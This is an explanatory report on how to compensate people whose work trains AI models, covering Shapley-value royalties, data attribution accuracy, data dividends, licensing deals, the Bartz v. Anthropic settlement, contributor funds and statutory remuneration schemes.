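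Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, give the usual case for calling the Shapley value fair. The payments add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount get the same amount, those who add nothing get nothing, and the values from two separate products can be summed. No other rule has all four properties. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value if payment should follow contribution, but it doesn't show that payment should follow contribution, and the formula doesn't include effort, need or consent.

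Measuring shares this way is also expensive, because the developer would have to train a model on every possible group of archives. Three archives form eight groups, counting the empty one, but twenty form more than a million.

### Tracing an output to its data

Retraining is the most direct kind of data attribution. The developer leaves out some data, trains the model again and compares how well the old and new models predict the same text. Doing this for every document in a large collection is infeasible, so researchers leave out random subsets and solve for the individual effects. This shortcut assumes, as *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) sets out, that the effect of removing a group roughly equals the sum of the effects of removing its members. Duplicates break that assumption, because removing either of two copies alone costs $0 but removing both costs, say, $60.

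Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They come from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take something the model produced and calculate how the model's error on it would change with a small change in each parameter. This list of numbers is the gradient.
2. Calculate the gradient for a training document in the same way.
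3. Correct for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradients themselves change as the parameters move.
4. Multiply the results. A high score means that training on the document probably pushed the model towards this output.

The influence of document z on output z′ is ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where L is the error, ∇L its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula assumes training has reached a point of minimum error, which is rarely true of language models. For a model with billions of parameters, H is also far too large to invert, so every practical version approximates it.

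Similarity search, which is much simpler, looks for training texts that share words or meaning with the output. But a text can resemble an output without having shaped it. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of mathematics problems in a training set and searched for them with a similarity method. It found 90% of the copies of problems the model had memorised and 94% of the copies of those it had not, so it was mostly detecting matching text.

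#### How accurate is it?

According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the standard check is whether attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. The result is a correlation, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets and 500 test texts to compare methods on language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. They also proposed a method called STRIDE, which learns small adjustments to a finished model that imitate the effect of training on each subset.

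| Method | Approach | Correlation at 1.38 billion parameters | Hours on one high-end chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Similarity search by shared words | 0.09 | 8 |
| GTE | Similarity search by meaning | 0.13 | 3 |
| LoGra | Influence function | 0.11 | 52 (estimated) |
| STRIDE | Imitated training on subsets | 0.17 | 10 |

The running times are manageable, at least for models this small, but the accuracy is poor. Even 0.17 is much closer to guessing than to measurement, and the influence function did slightly worse than a similarity search that took three hours. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, found that no method performed best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough.

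Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more intuitive test. They removed every sentence linking the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and retrained the model. For facts the new model no longer got right, they checked whether influence functions would have picked out the missing sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, and in models trained on Wikipedia the best result was 26%. Results for grammar varied more. Up to 86% of the top ten were correct for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% were correct for words such as "himself", which a plain keyword search found every time. The models were small, with training sets of at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

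Some of these apparent failures may be sentences that influenced the model without stating the fact. With one method, 66% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names, and such sentences might still have helped the model learn. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes the same gap between influencing an answer and stating it, and reports that it narrows in larger models. The gap matters for payment because a historian who established a date may deserve credit for it, but attribution scores could instead credit a thousand people who mentioned the city.

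Developers could also influence the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on twenty old books and treated fifteen of them as the property of authors who had to be paid. They then trained it further on the authors' books and made it partly unlearn the five free ones. The authors' share fell from 72 cents of each dollar to 26 cents under TRAK, an attribution method that uses gradients, and to 60 cents under LoGra. This happened because a model makes smaller errors on text it has learned well. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so credit moves to text it has learned less well.

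An AI judge found that the altered model imitated the authors' style better than before, but the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of their text fell from 68% to 48%. A company would be unlikely to damage a commercial model that badly to save on royalties. Further training alone lowered accuracy only to about 61% but still cut the authors' share by 7% to 9%. This is more worrying because developers do this kind of training anyway and a motive would be hard to prove.

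Contributors cannot check any of these scores themselves. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* calls attribution "still largely unsolved" and notes that commercial services don't disclose the training data needed for it.

### Royalties by Shapley value

Measurement becomes easier when there are only a few owners. Wang and colleagues propose using Shapley values to divide the money from each AI-generated work among copyright owners. They value the data from a group of owners by how much it raises the log probability that a model produces that work, compared with a model trained only on public-domain material. They then calculate each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero and convert the rest into percentages.

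Researchers tested a way to measure contributors' shares by adapting an image model to different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. When the finished model produced a picture in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. A second test used a language model and five text collections. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

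The percentages are less convincing when nobody's data is relevant. Wang and colleagues asked for a Coca-Cola logo from a model adapted to the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which the paper presents as evidence that the method avoids disproportionate payments. But the percentages always add up to 100, so the four companies would split the royalties on a logo none of them had contributed to. A sensible scheme would require a minimum contribution before paying anyone.

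Owners can also cheat by copying. If the owner of archive A registers it a second time under another name, there are three identical archives, each worth $20, so A's owner gets $40 and B's owner gets $20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and leave it to future work.

The Shapley value can also be used to decide how much the developer should keep, by counting the developer as one more participant, without whom the data earns nothing. In the example with three archives, the developer would get $60, A and B $10 each, and C $20. If there were 99 identical archives instead of two, the developer would get $79.40 and the owner of each copy less than a cent. The Shapley value corrects the worst fault of leave-one-out, but it still favors whoever is hardest to replace. The result also depends on there being only one possible developer. If a rival could build an equally good model, the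 developers would be partly interchangeable too, and the contributors' share would rise.

According to Wang and colleagues, this approach works best with a handful of owners whose data makes a noticeable difference. It could help divide money between a few large picture agencies, for example. For very small sources, they expect shares to be minimal and possibly dominated by noise, because two training runs on the same data never produce quite the same model.

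### Paying on a noisy score

If the scores are unreliable, a contract could simply put less weight on them. This is the idea behind Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, a July paper on AI music. In their model, a platform pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty:

payment = f + ρ × (attribution score × revenue)

Here f is the fee and ρ is the royalty rate. Creators like income but dislike swings in it, so the model subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of their payments and with their risk aversion, α. The other important quantity is informativeness, I, which is how much a creator's true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by one unit. With purely random errors it lies between 0 (the score reveals nothing) and 1 (the score is as good as the truth). The recommended royalty rate is then:

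ρ = I / α, limited to between 0 and 1

For a creator with a risk aversion of 2, attribution with an informativeness of 0.8 gives a royalty rate of 40% on the revenue attributed to her music. An informativeness of 0.1 gives only 5%, and nearly all her pay should come as a fixed fee. Pay should therefore shift from royalties to fixed fees as attribution gets noisier.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform interested only in profit would never offer a royalty in this model, however good the attribution, because it would have to pay creators extra for accepting the risk and would get nothing in return. The formula applies only if the platform, an auditor or a regulator also wants pay to follow contribution, a moral or political aim that the model assumes.

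The size of the fixed fee is also a problem, because the platform pays just enough to stop the creator from walking away, and that amount falls as AI music replaces the creator's own sales. A contract can therefore be the best one available in the model and still be what the exploitation argument objects to.

To see which contract suits current technology, the researchers adapted an audio model to the music of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each leaving out a different artist. On 200 generated clips, they compared the measured effect of leaving out each artist with the scores from two attribution methods. At most one artist's score was precise enough to justify a royalty-based contract. In a similar test with melodies and chords from 100 artists, no artist's score was precise enough. Closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative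 to the noise.

The two audio methods ranked artists about equally well, but the typical size of their scores differed by a factor of roughly a thousand. This difference hardly matters for finding the most relevant songs, but it matters a lot if royalties depend on the scores. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) has a related limitation. Its method attributes images with much less computation, but it preserves only the ranking of the training images and may lose how much each one counted.

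Zhang and colleagues also use leave-one-out as the ground truth in their tests. By this measure, two artists with nearly the same style could each appear to contribute almost nothing, because removing one leaves the other in the training data. Even a perfectly precise method would give that result. Better attribution would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't settle how to define a contribution.

### What formulas did to data dividends

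Researchers found problems with payment by formula before chatbots became popular. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" that would give people a share of the profits from their data. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists six decisions that the designers of any such scheme must make: who funds it, who runs it, which systems it covers, which years count, whether the money goes to individuals or to public projects, and how to value each piece of data.

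They concentrated on valuation and simulated payouts on ten datasets. These covered incomes, credit, bank marketing, house prices, heart disease, breast cancer, spam, Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and pictures of clothing. Influence functions supplied an estimate of how much each item helped or harmed a model. But some estimates were negative, and nobody expected people to pay the government for having supplied bad data, so the researchers tried four ways of turning the estimates into money:

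- Shift subtracts the lowest score from every score, so that the lowest becomes zero.
- Absolute value counts harm as if it were help, because a misleading example can show developers what is wrong with a model, and then applies the same subtraction.
- Clipping pays nothing for harmful data.
- Binning pays everyone at or above the median twice as much as everyone below it.

An invented case with four people shows how much this choice matters.

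| Effect on the model | Shift | Absolute value | Clipping | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 38% | 17% | 80% | 33% |
| +1 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| −1 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| −16 | 0% | 83% | 0% | 17% |

In the simulations, absolute value and clipping concentrated the money heavily. Some payout distributions had a Gini index of around 80, compared with 39 for incomes in the United States, where 0 means everyone gets the same and 100 means one person gets everything. Shift gave nearly equal payouts when each person supplied one item, but not for Yelp and Amazon, where a few people wrote a large share of the reviews. Adding up each reviewer's effects before applying shift made the payouts almost equal again.

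The payouts also differed by sex, age and race. The absolute-value rule gave men a median payment 2.5 times that of women on the income dataset, and gave people under 40 a median payment 1.5 times that of older people on the credit dataset. Each record described a person, so someone could earn less because her age, sex or job was less useful to the model, and it is hard to see how anyone could deserve that.

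These were simple classifiers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about modern language models. The influence estimates were also much less accurate for the one neural network in the study than for the simplest models. But negative scores are still a problem. Five years later, Wang and colleagues chose to clip them when calculating royalties, apparently without testing how this would affect inequality.

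### Replacement cost, marginal value and market price

Another approach is to price the work that went into the data, without considering the model. In their position paper *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The paper is the source of the very large labour estimate that The Skeptic reported.

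At that rate, a novel of 70,000 words costs about $150. Even so, the text would usually have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, counting chips, energy and, for some models, salaries. Several datasets would have cost more than $10 billion. The cost exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies examined, and all of it for three. Revenues have grown since then. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 would cover one $10 billion dataset, though training sets have been growing too.

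The estimate is deliberately low because it allows no time for thinking, research or editing. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million. The estimate is too high, however, as a guide to what developers owe. Rather than commission trillions of words at this price, a company would train on less text, repeat the text it had or use works with free licences. Kandpal and Raffel recommend research into all three. Employers, publishers or readers have also already paid many of the writers.

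The possible prices for the woman's twelve hours vary widely. At $3.85 an hour, the replacement cost is $46.20, or more if she spent time preparing. The marginal value is close to zero as long as 24 other speakers remain in the archive. The market price depends on who controls access. The company pays nothing if anyone can download the archive, but if the archive is the only source for the language and can refuse access, it might get a good part of the $200,000 a year that the company earns there.

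Replacement cost measures what the contributor put in, while marginal value measures how much worse the model would be without the contribution. Market price depends on the alternatives available to each side, so it partly reflects bargaining power. More accurate attribution could improve only the estimate of marginal value. It would not help someone who thinks contributors should be paid for their time, or a court that must imagine a fair bargain between a contributor and the company.

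### Can simple rules replace measurement?

A scheme has to set the total paid to contributors and decide how to divide it. Individual scores are useful only for the division, and even there they are optional. A developer could pay a fixed percentage of its revenue into a fund that pays every contributor the same amount. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties because contributors would gain if a model became very profitable. The music paper's objection that noisy scores make royalties risky does not apply to this fund, because it uses no scores.

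Equal payment is less crude than it sounds. Under the Shapley value, people whose data is interchangeable receive equal pay, and most contributors to a large dataset probably have interchangeable data, or nearly so. Vincent and colleagues found very little difference between paying for measured influence under the shift rule and paying the same for every item. They also cite a proof that, for a broad class of learning methods, equal values approximate leave-one-out values within a known margin of error. In the experiment by Keating and colleagues, 15 of the 20 books earned their authors 72 cents of each dollar before any tampering, compared with the 75 cents they would have received under equal payment per book. But the test drew its prompts equally from all the books, so the two numbers were likely to be close.

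The unit of payment still matters. Paying per work rewards people for splitting one long story into sixty short ones, and paying per word or per hour rewards padding. Paying per person avoids both problems but requires proof of identity to stop one person from registering many times. All three rules require knowing who made what, but most web pages carry no machine-readable record of their author, as Kandpal and Raffel note. Platforms and publishers usually know whom to pay, which is one reason company-run contributor funds and music collecting societies already divide money by simple rules.

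Equal payments also become tiny when the group is very large. A 1% share of Anthropic's half-year revenue would be $163 million, or 16 cents each for a billion contributors. Sending each payment would probably cost more than that.

Uniform payment has a drawback even in smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that creators with a distinctive style tend to leave first when everyone gets the same contract, because they have better alternatives and are harder to replace. This is a good objection to equal pay for new licences, but a much weaker one for data a company has already used, because those contributors can no longer leave. Some people also want recognition more than money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* suggests that a blanket licence might satisfy some financial interests without detailed attribution, but an expert trying to build a reputation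 needs her name on the work.

A reasonable compromise is to measure large groups and use a simple rule within them. A developer can detect the effect of removing every recording in a language, even if the effect of removing one speaker's is too small to detect. In the example from the start, a fund that shared out 1% of revenue by the hour of recording gave the woman's language $300 a year, while a tenth of local sales came to $20,000. Split equally among 25 speakers, those amounts are $12 and $800 each. The choice between the two rules matters far more to her than whether her stories were slightly more useful than her neighbour's.

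## Who has been paid so far, and did it help them?

People have been paid for training data in three ways. Developers buy licences from aggregators, which may pass on part of the fee. A few aggregators run contributor funds, which use a formula to divide some of that income among contributors. Courts can also make developers pay for unlawful copying, and one lawsuit over pirated books appears to have brought individuals far more than any licence.

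### Licences between companies

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled 73 publicly disclosed data deals, dated 2016 to 2025, in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, where "generators" are the people who produce the data. The researchers used press reports, company announcements and filings, and checked their list against other public ones. Of the deals, 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic publishing and 14 for material from platform users. OpenAI was the buyer in 24.

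Only 16 of the deals have a public price. Fifteen of them, worth $677.3 million in total, mention no share for the people who made the data. The other, a 2024 licence from the book publisher HarperCollins, offered authors $2,500 per book. Jia and colleagues conclude that most of the value goes to aggregators and that documented royalties for creators round to zero.

The conclusion is probably right for platforms, but the figures are rougher than they look. The $2,500 is the price of one book, so it isn't directly comparable with the $677.3 million total. If a thousand authors had accepted, they would have received $2.5 million, still only 0.4% of the total. The total also combines one year of Google's licence with Reddit ($60 million) with all five years of OpenAI's contract with News Corp ($250 million). Four of the 73 "deals" are lawsuits, and the status of six more is unclear.

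A bigger problem is that none of the eight Shutterstock deals on the list is marked as sharing revenue, although Shutterstock pays its photographers through a contributor fund. Those deals brought in at least $100 million of the total, so some of that money probably reached individuals. The study therefore shows more clearly that companies don't disclose what they pass on than that they pass on nothing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many deals are confidential and that their sample leans towards large deals and American and English-language ones.

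The study's count of six deals that share revenue with creators is generous. Two of them, by the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, which are aggregators themselves. HarperCollins pays a flat fee, not a share of revenue. The other three are by Adobe, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music company Mubert, and the study lists no public amount for any of them.

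How much money reaches individuals depends a lot on the kind of aggregator. Reddit's data licences were worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of it. They had accepted terms of service that let the company reuse their writing, mostly before ChatGPT was released. Other platforms have since rewritten their terms to allow AI training, even though the US Federal Trade Commission warned that changing terms quietly could be deceptive.

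News publishers mostly sell access for a fixed sum and a fixed period. The Associated Press, for example, agreed to a two-year flat fee with OpenAI. As far as is publicly known, these contracts don't give even the publishers a share of what the model earns. Reporters get something extra only if their employer chooses to pay it or their contract requires it.

Academic publishers have earned money from work they often didn't pay for. Taylor & Francis made $75 million from two deals, and Wiley expected $44 million from another. According to press reports that Jia and colleagues cite, Wiley's authors could not opt out, while Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors asking them to opt in. Asking authors first is clearly better for consent, but it doesn't settle what they should get.

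The music deals in the study are small deals with companies such as the distributor Symphonic and the music library AudioSparx, and none of the three largest record companies appears. The second-largest sum in the list, $72.8 million, went to Tempus, a health-data company, with no share recorded for patients.

Jia and colleagues blame three faults that reinforce one another. Aggregators bargain on behalf of people who have no say, buyers pay lump sums before anyone knows what the data is worth, and records of who made what get lost. An audit they cite found that over 70% of more than 1,800 datasets lacked licence information. They propose a marketplace that would test samples of data on small models, set prices by how much the samples improved those models, and record whose data went where. Nobody has built it, and it would depend on the same uncertain estimates of contribution as Shapley-based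 royalties. They concede that prices could still collapse for data that is easy to replace.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to a court settlement worth more than twice the $677.3 million in disclosed licences. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued the company in 2024 for copying their books. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate libraries.

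Anthropic's defence was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, as Publishers Weekly reported. But he found that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, which Anthropic had also done.

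Alsup's reasoning on training favoured developers. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, he accepted Anthropic's copying of entire books because large quantities of good text were reasonably necessary for training and the company did not reveal the copies to the public. He was much harsher about piracy. In a passage reproduced by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he called it "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even when a developer immediately uses the copies for training and then discards them. But he didn't need to rest the decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

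Rightsholders welcomed Alsup's ruling on piracy but not his analysis of training. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that he glossed over the market factor, which it considers the most important factor in fair use. The unjust enrichment argument also relies on market harm. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys and scans one copy of a novel owes the novelist nothing beyond the price of that copy.

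#### The settlement

The authors had lost their claim over training but had a strong one over the downloads. American copyright law allows damages for each work without proof of a loss, from $200 to $150,000 according to the notice to authors. For the 482,460 works in the case, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the usual award of $750 per work, and about $72 billion at the maximum. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

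The settlement comes to about $3,000 per work, four times the usual award, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment is the same no matter how many copies a book sold, so no one had to measure how much each book contributed to a model.

The settlement covers only a small part of what Anthropic downloaded, even allowing for duplicates. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its copyright owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Several objectors, including a group of Italian publishers, asked the court to include more books. The court refused, though the copyright owners of excluded books can still sue. The woman who recorded her stories for an archive would not have qualified, because an archive recording has no ISBN and she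 would have had no reason to register it in the US.

By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the eligible works, while valid opt-outs covered only 1,802. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, later reduced the request to $187.5 million, and received about $101.5 million. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the award at $2,953 an hour, nearly as much as the payment for one book.

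Writers have begun to receive money from the Anthropic copyright settlement, but they have not yet been paid in full. The official settlement website announced a first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, covering about 70% of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this instalment reached writers that week, at $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works. This implies a total of roughly $3,150 per work. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reported on 20 November that Anthropic still had to pay in the last $450 million, and that its stock-market listing made that sum due within 30 days.

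Not all of this goes to authors. A self-published author who holds all the rights keeps the full amount. For a traditionally published book, the default is an even split with the publisher, which leaves the author about $1,575, less than the $2,500 HarperCollins offered for a voluntary licence. Educational books have no default, so the split depends on the contract. Payment for disputed works must wait for a later round. In October an association of textbook authors told the judge that the dispute process was confusing, buggy and biased toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026).

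#### What the money was for

Anthropic told the court that no language model it had released commercially was trained on any part of the two pirate datasets in the settlement. If so, the $3,000 is compensation for downloading and keeping stolen copies, not a price for training data, and an author whose book Anthropic bought and scanned gets nothing. Many people, however, understand the settlement as Fortune (2026) described it, as payment for using pirated books to train Claude.

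The authors did not get a stake in Claude either. The sum is fixed, and equals about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The stock-market listing brought the last instalment forward but did not increase it. Some objectors asked for licensing schemes, credit in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, but the court ruled that these went beyond the settlement. Besides the money, the authors got Anthropic's agreement to destroy the pirated files, except any it is legally required to preserve.

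They also gave up fairly little. The settlement ends claims over past copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. It leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's later conduct. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* stresses that the settlement does not cap future claims, but nor does it guarantee a minimum for them. A developer that obtains its books lawfully can avoid this particular liability, so the next group of authors may have much less to bargain with.

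### Contributor funds

Contributor funds are closer to benefit sharing in the ordinary sense, because they pay individuals out of AI income. Shutterstock licenses its contributors' pictures to developers, sets aside a percentage of the revenue and divides it among the contributors in proportion to how much each contributed. Adobe has an arrangement for photographers whose pictures trained its image generator, Firefly, and ElevenLabs has one for voice actors.

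It is hard to tell how much a typical contributor gets. In a hypothetical case, a picture agency earns $25 million from a licence and shares 20% of it equally across its 500 million pictures. Each picture earns one cent, so a photographer with 2,000 pictures receives $20. A voice marketplace with the same income and a few hundred actors could pay each of them far more.

Dividing the fund by volume is simple but rewards padding. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* points out that pictures now cost almost nothing to generate, so people may upload large numbers of AI-made ones to collect a bigger share unless the platform can recognise them. Honest photographers would then get less of the fund, and developers would be paying for the output of other models when they wanted human work. Detection is unreliable, especially after someone has resized or edited a picture, and a screenshot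 can remove some kinds of label.

The paper's alternative doesn't require detection. In its mathematical model, a creator can make something by hand, at a cost, or use AI for free. Handmade work fits the creator's own niche, while the AI model's tendencies determine which niche its output fits. Similar items compete for the same audience, so each earns less as their number grows. Without intervention, most creators use AI, and the platform ends up with too much of the popular kinds of content and too little for niche tastes.

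The platform can improve on this by paying a fixed bonus for every item that earns more than a certain amount, however it was made. A thousand similar AI sunsets would share one audience, so each would probably miss the threshold, but a drawing for a neglected niche could pass it. The bonus encourages more handmade work of this kind and can raise the platform's profit, although some AI content remains under every payment scheme in the model.

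This is a sensible defence against spam, but it changes what the payment is for. A photograph of a rare crop disease may never sell and still be very useful for training. The storyteller's recordings would miss most thresholds because her language has only 40,000 speakers. The payment model also excludes people who put real effort into guiding an AI tool, who are likely to be the hardest to tell apart from other creators.

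### When a revenue share replaces a creator's sales

Even an honest fund can change how a platform treats its contributors. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a site that, like Shutterstock, sells both human-made and AI-made content. The model uses no data from real platforms, so it can show how the effect could arise but not how common it is.

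Two creators sell pictures on the platform, and one is better than the other. Customers' tastes lie along a line with a creator at each end, and customers value a creator's pictures less the further their tastes are from that creator. The platform also sells pictures from an AI system trained on both creators' work, which match every customer's taste exactly. It sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Creators receive a fixed share of their own sales, incur a cost to stay on the platform and can leave. If a creator leaves, the AI loses her work as training data and gets worse.

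Luo and colleagues then compare two rules. Without payment, the platform keeps all the AI income, and creators must allow training to sell on the site. With payment, creators may opt out of training, and those who take part split a share of the AI income equally.

The table applies the values from the paper's illustration to 1,000 customers, with amounts in dollars. The better creator's pictures are worth at most $70 to a customer and the weaker creator's at most $40. The creators' share is 30%, and staying on the site costs the weaker creator about $520. Consumer surplus is what the pictures are worth to customers minus what they pay. Total surplus is the sum of the gains to customers, creators and the platform.

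| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none on sale | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who choose AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
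| Weaker creator's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total surplus | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

In the middle column, the platform would like more people to buy AI pictures, because it keeps the full $55 from each of those but only 70% of $35.10 from a creator's picture. It could steer customers towards AI by raising the price of the creators' work. But the weaker creator is only just covering her costs, so any further increase would make her leave and take her data with her. The platform needs that data, so it doesn't raise the price further, and she keeps her sales.

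Payment removes that protection. The AI system brings in about $50,900, and the creators get 30% of it, or roughly $7,600 each. That is enough to keep the weaker creator on the platform even if she never sells another picture. So the platform raises the price of human work to $62.50, more than anyone would pay for hers, and she ends up only supplying training data. The AI pictures are no better or cheaper than before.

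She earns far more this way, so the payment is hardly a failure for her. Customers are worse off, because those who switch to AI pay exactly what the picture is worth to them, and the few who still buy from the better creator pay much more than they used to. Total surplus still rises because more people get a picture that matches their taste. Luo and colleagues treat protecting creators' sales and protecting their income as separate aims, and a policy can achieve one while undermining the other. A creator may reasonably care about both, since customers also bring reputation and commissions, which their model leaves out.

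The platform earns less in the last column, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. When creators' costs are higher, it may choose to pay them, because keeping them through sales becomes expensive. The gap between the two rules also widens as AI improves. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI and creators' sales stay the same, but with payment it keeps raising the price of human work until AI pictures are as good as the better creator's, and then neither creator sells anything.

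The weaker creator still loses her sales if we assume that customers need moderate effort to get the AI picture they want, but she regains some if the effort is great enough. Dividing the AI income by contribution moves money to the better creator without bringing back the weaker creator's customers. If the weaker creator's data adds very little to the AI's quality, her smaller share may no longer cover her costs, whereas an equal split can keep her on the site.

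The model's assumption that there are only two creators matters more. Each is essential to the AI, so the platform works hard to keep the weaker one. On a site with a million photographers, losing one would hardly affect the AI, and the platform would have little reason to protect any one photographer's sales. The model also assumes that the AI earns nothing without the creators' data. That is doubtful for a platform that can start from a strong general-purpose AI model, though it may hold for a specialised collection.

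The result depends above all on creators being able to withdraw their data, which is realistic where a training licence must be renewed or the platform needs a steady supply of new work. Luo and colleagues accept that a platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect sales, even when it pays nothing. Most data in today's foundation models is probably like this old work, because a developer rarely has to give back a story or photograph it has already copied. Its contributors can't protect their sales by threatening to leave, so a payment would cost them much less than it costs the weaker creator in the model.

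## Could the law make developers pay everyone at once?

A developer that already holds a copy of someone's work has little reason to pay for it, and even a willing developer could not afford to bargain with everyone. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) makes the general point that arranging permission can cost more than the permission itself. Suppose a training set contains work by ten million people, and that finding them, checking who holds the rights and agreeing a price costs €50 per person. The developer would spend €500 million before paying any contributor, and most of the works would be worth far less to it than €50.

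Licensing therefore tends to happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, according to *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper by Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge. Small developers and individual creators both lose out.

Some people blame developers' unwillingness more than the cost of licensing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensing, told a committee of the UK Parliament that there was no technical obstacle to licensing, and counted at least 30 very large deals before 2025. Reema Selhi, another witness, said many rightsholders gain nothing from these deals because AI companies don't think they need permission. Cost and unwillingness probably both matter. Even a willing developer couldn't have found the author of every forum post, but it could have licensed a publisher's whole catalogue.

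Collecting societies, the traditional answer to this problem, license many people's works together and divide the income. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) traces them to nineteenth-century music, where composers could not negotiate separately over every public performance. The Center sells collective licences itself and wants voluntary ones for AI. But a voluntary society normally represents only its members, and most contributors to a foundation model have never joined one.

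### How a statutory payment works

Statutory remuneration replaces individual agreements with a legal duty to pay, so developers don't have to find the woman who recorded her stories before training on them. Many European countries already handle home copying this way. The price of a phone or a blank disc includes a small levy, and collecting societies share out the proceeds.

The copyright scholar Christophe Geiger wants to extend "remunerated exceptions" to commercial AI training, with payments going directly to authors, Infojustice reports. Existing schemes have raised significant sums, and some divide the money equally between authors and producers.

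Anyone designing a scheme has to decide what triggers the duty to pay, what the rate applies to, who collects the money and who receives it. The trigger largely determines whether companies can avoid paying. If training triggers the duty, a company can train in another country, but a duty triggered by sales is harder to avoid because the customers stay where they are. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal, would charge for both major training runs and high-volume use of models. *Remuneration for AI Training*, a chapter about journalists, would instead charge the companies that offer generative AI for media production and the media companies that use it.

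The rate matters less than the income it applies to. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a Dutch language model whose developers promised rightsholders 50% of its licence revenue. If the model can't compete, as benchmarks so far suggest, rightsholders will get almost nothing. To use invented figures, 50% of €1 million is €500,000, while 1% of a €20 billion market is €200 million. Partly for this reason, the article favours a levy on the revenue from all commercial uses of models trained on publicly available information.

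### Open Future's proposal

Open Future published its paper on 10 November 2026 as a contribution to a European Commission consultation. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make protected content easier for AI developers to obtain. Open Future thinks these aims will keep conflicting as long as both depend on individual deals.

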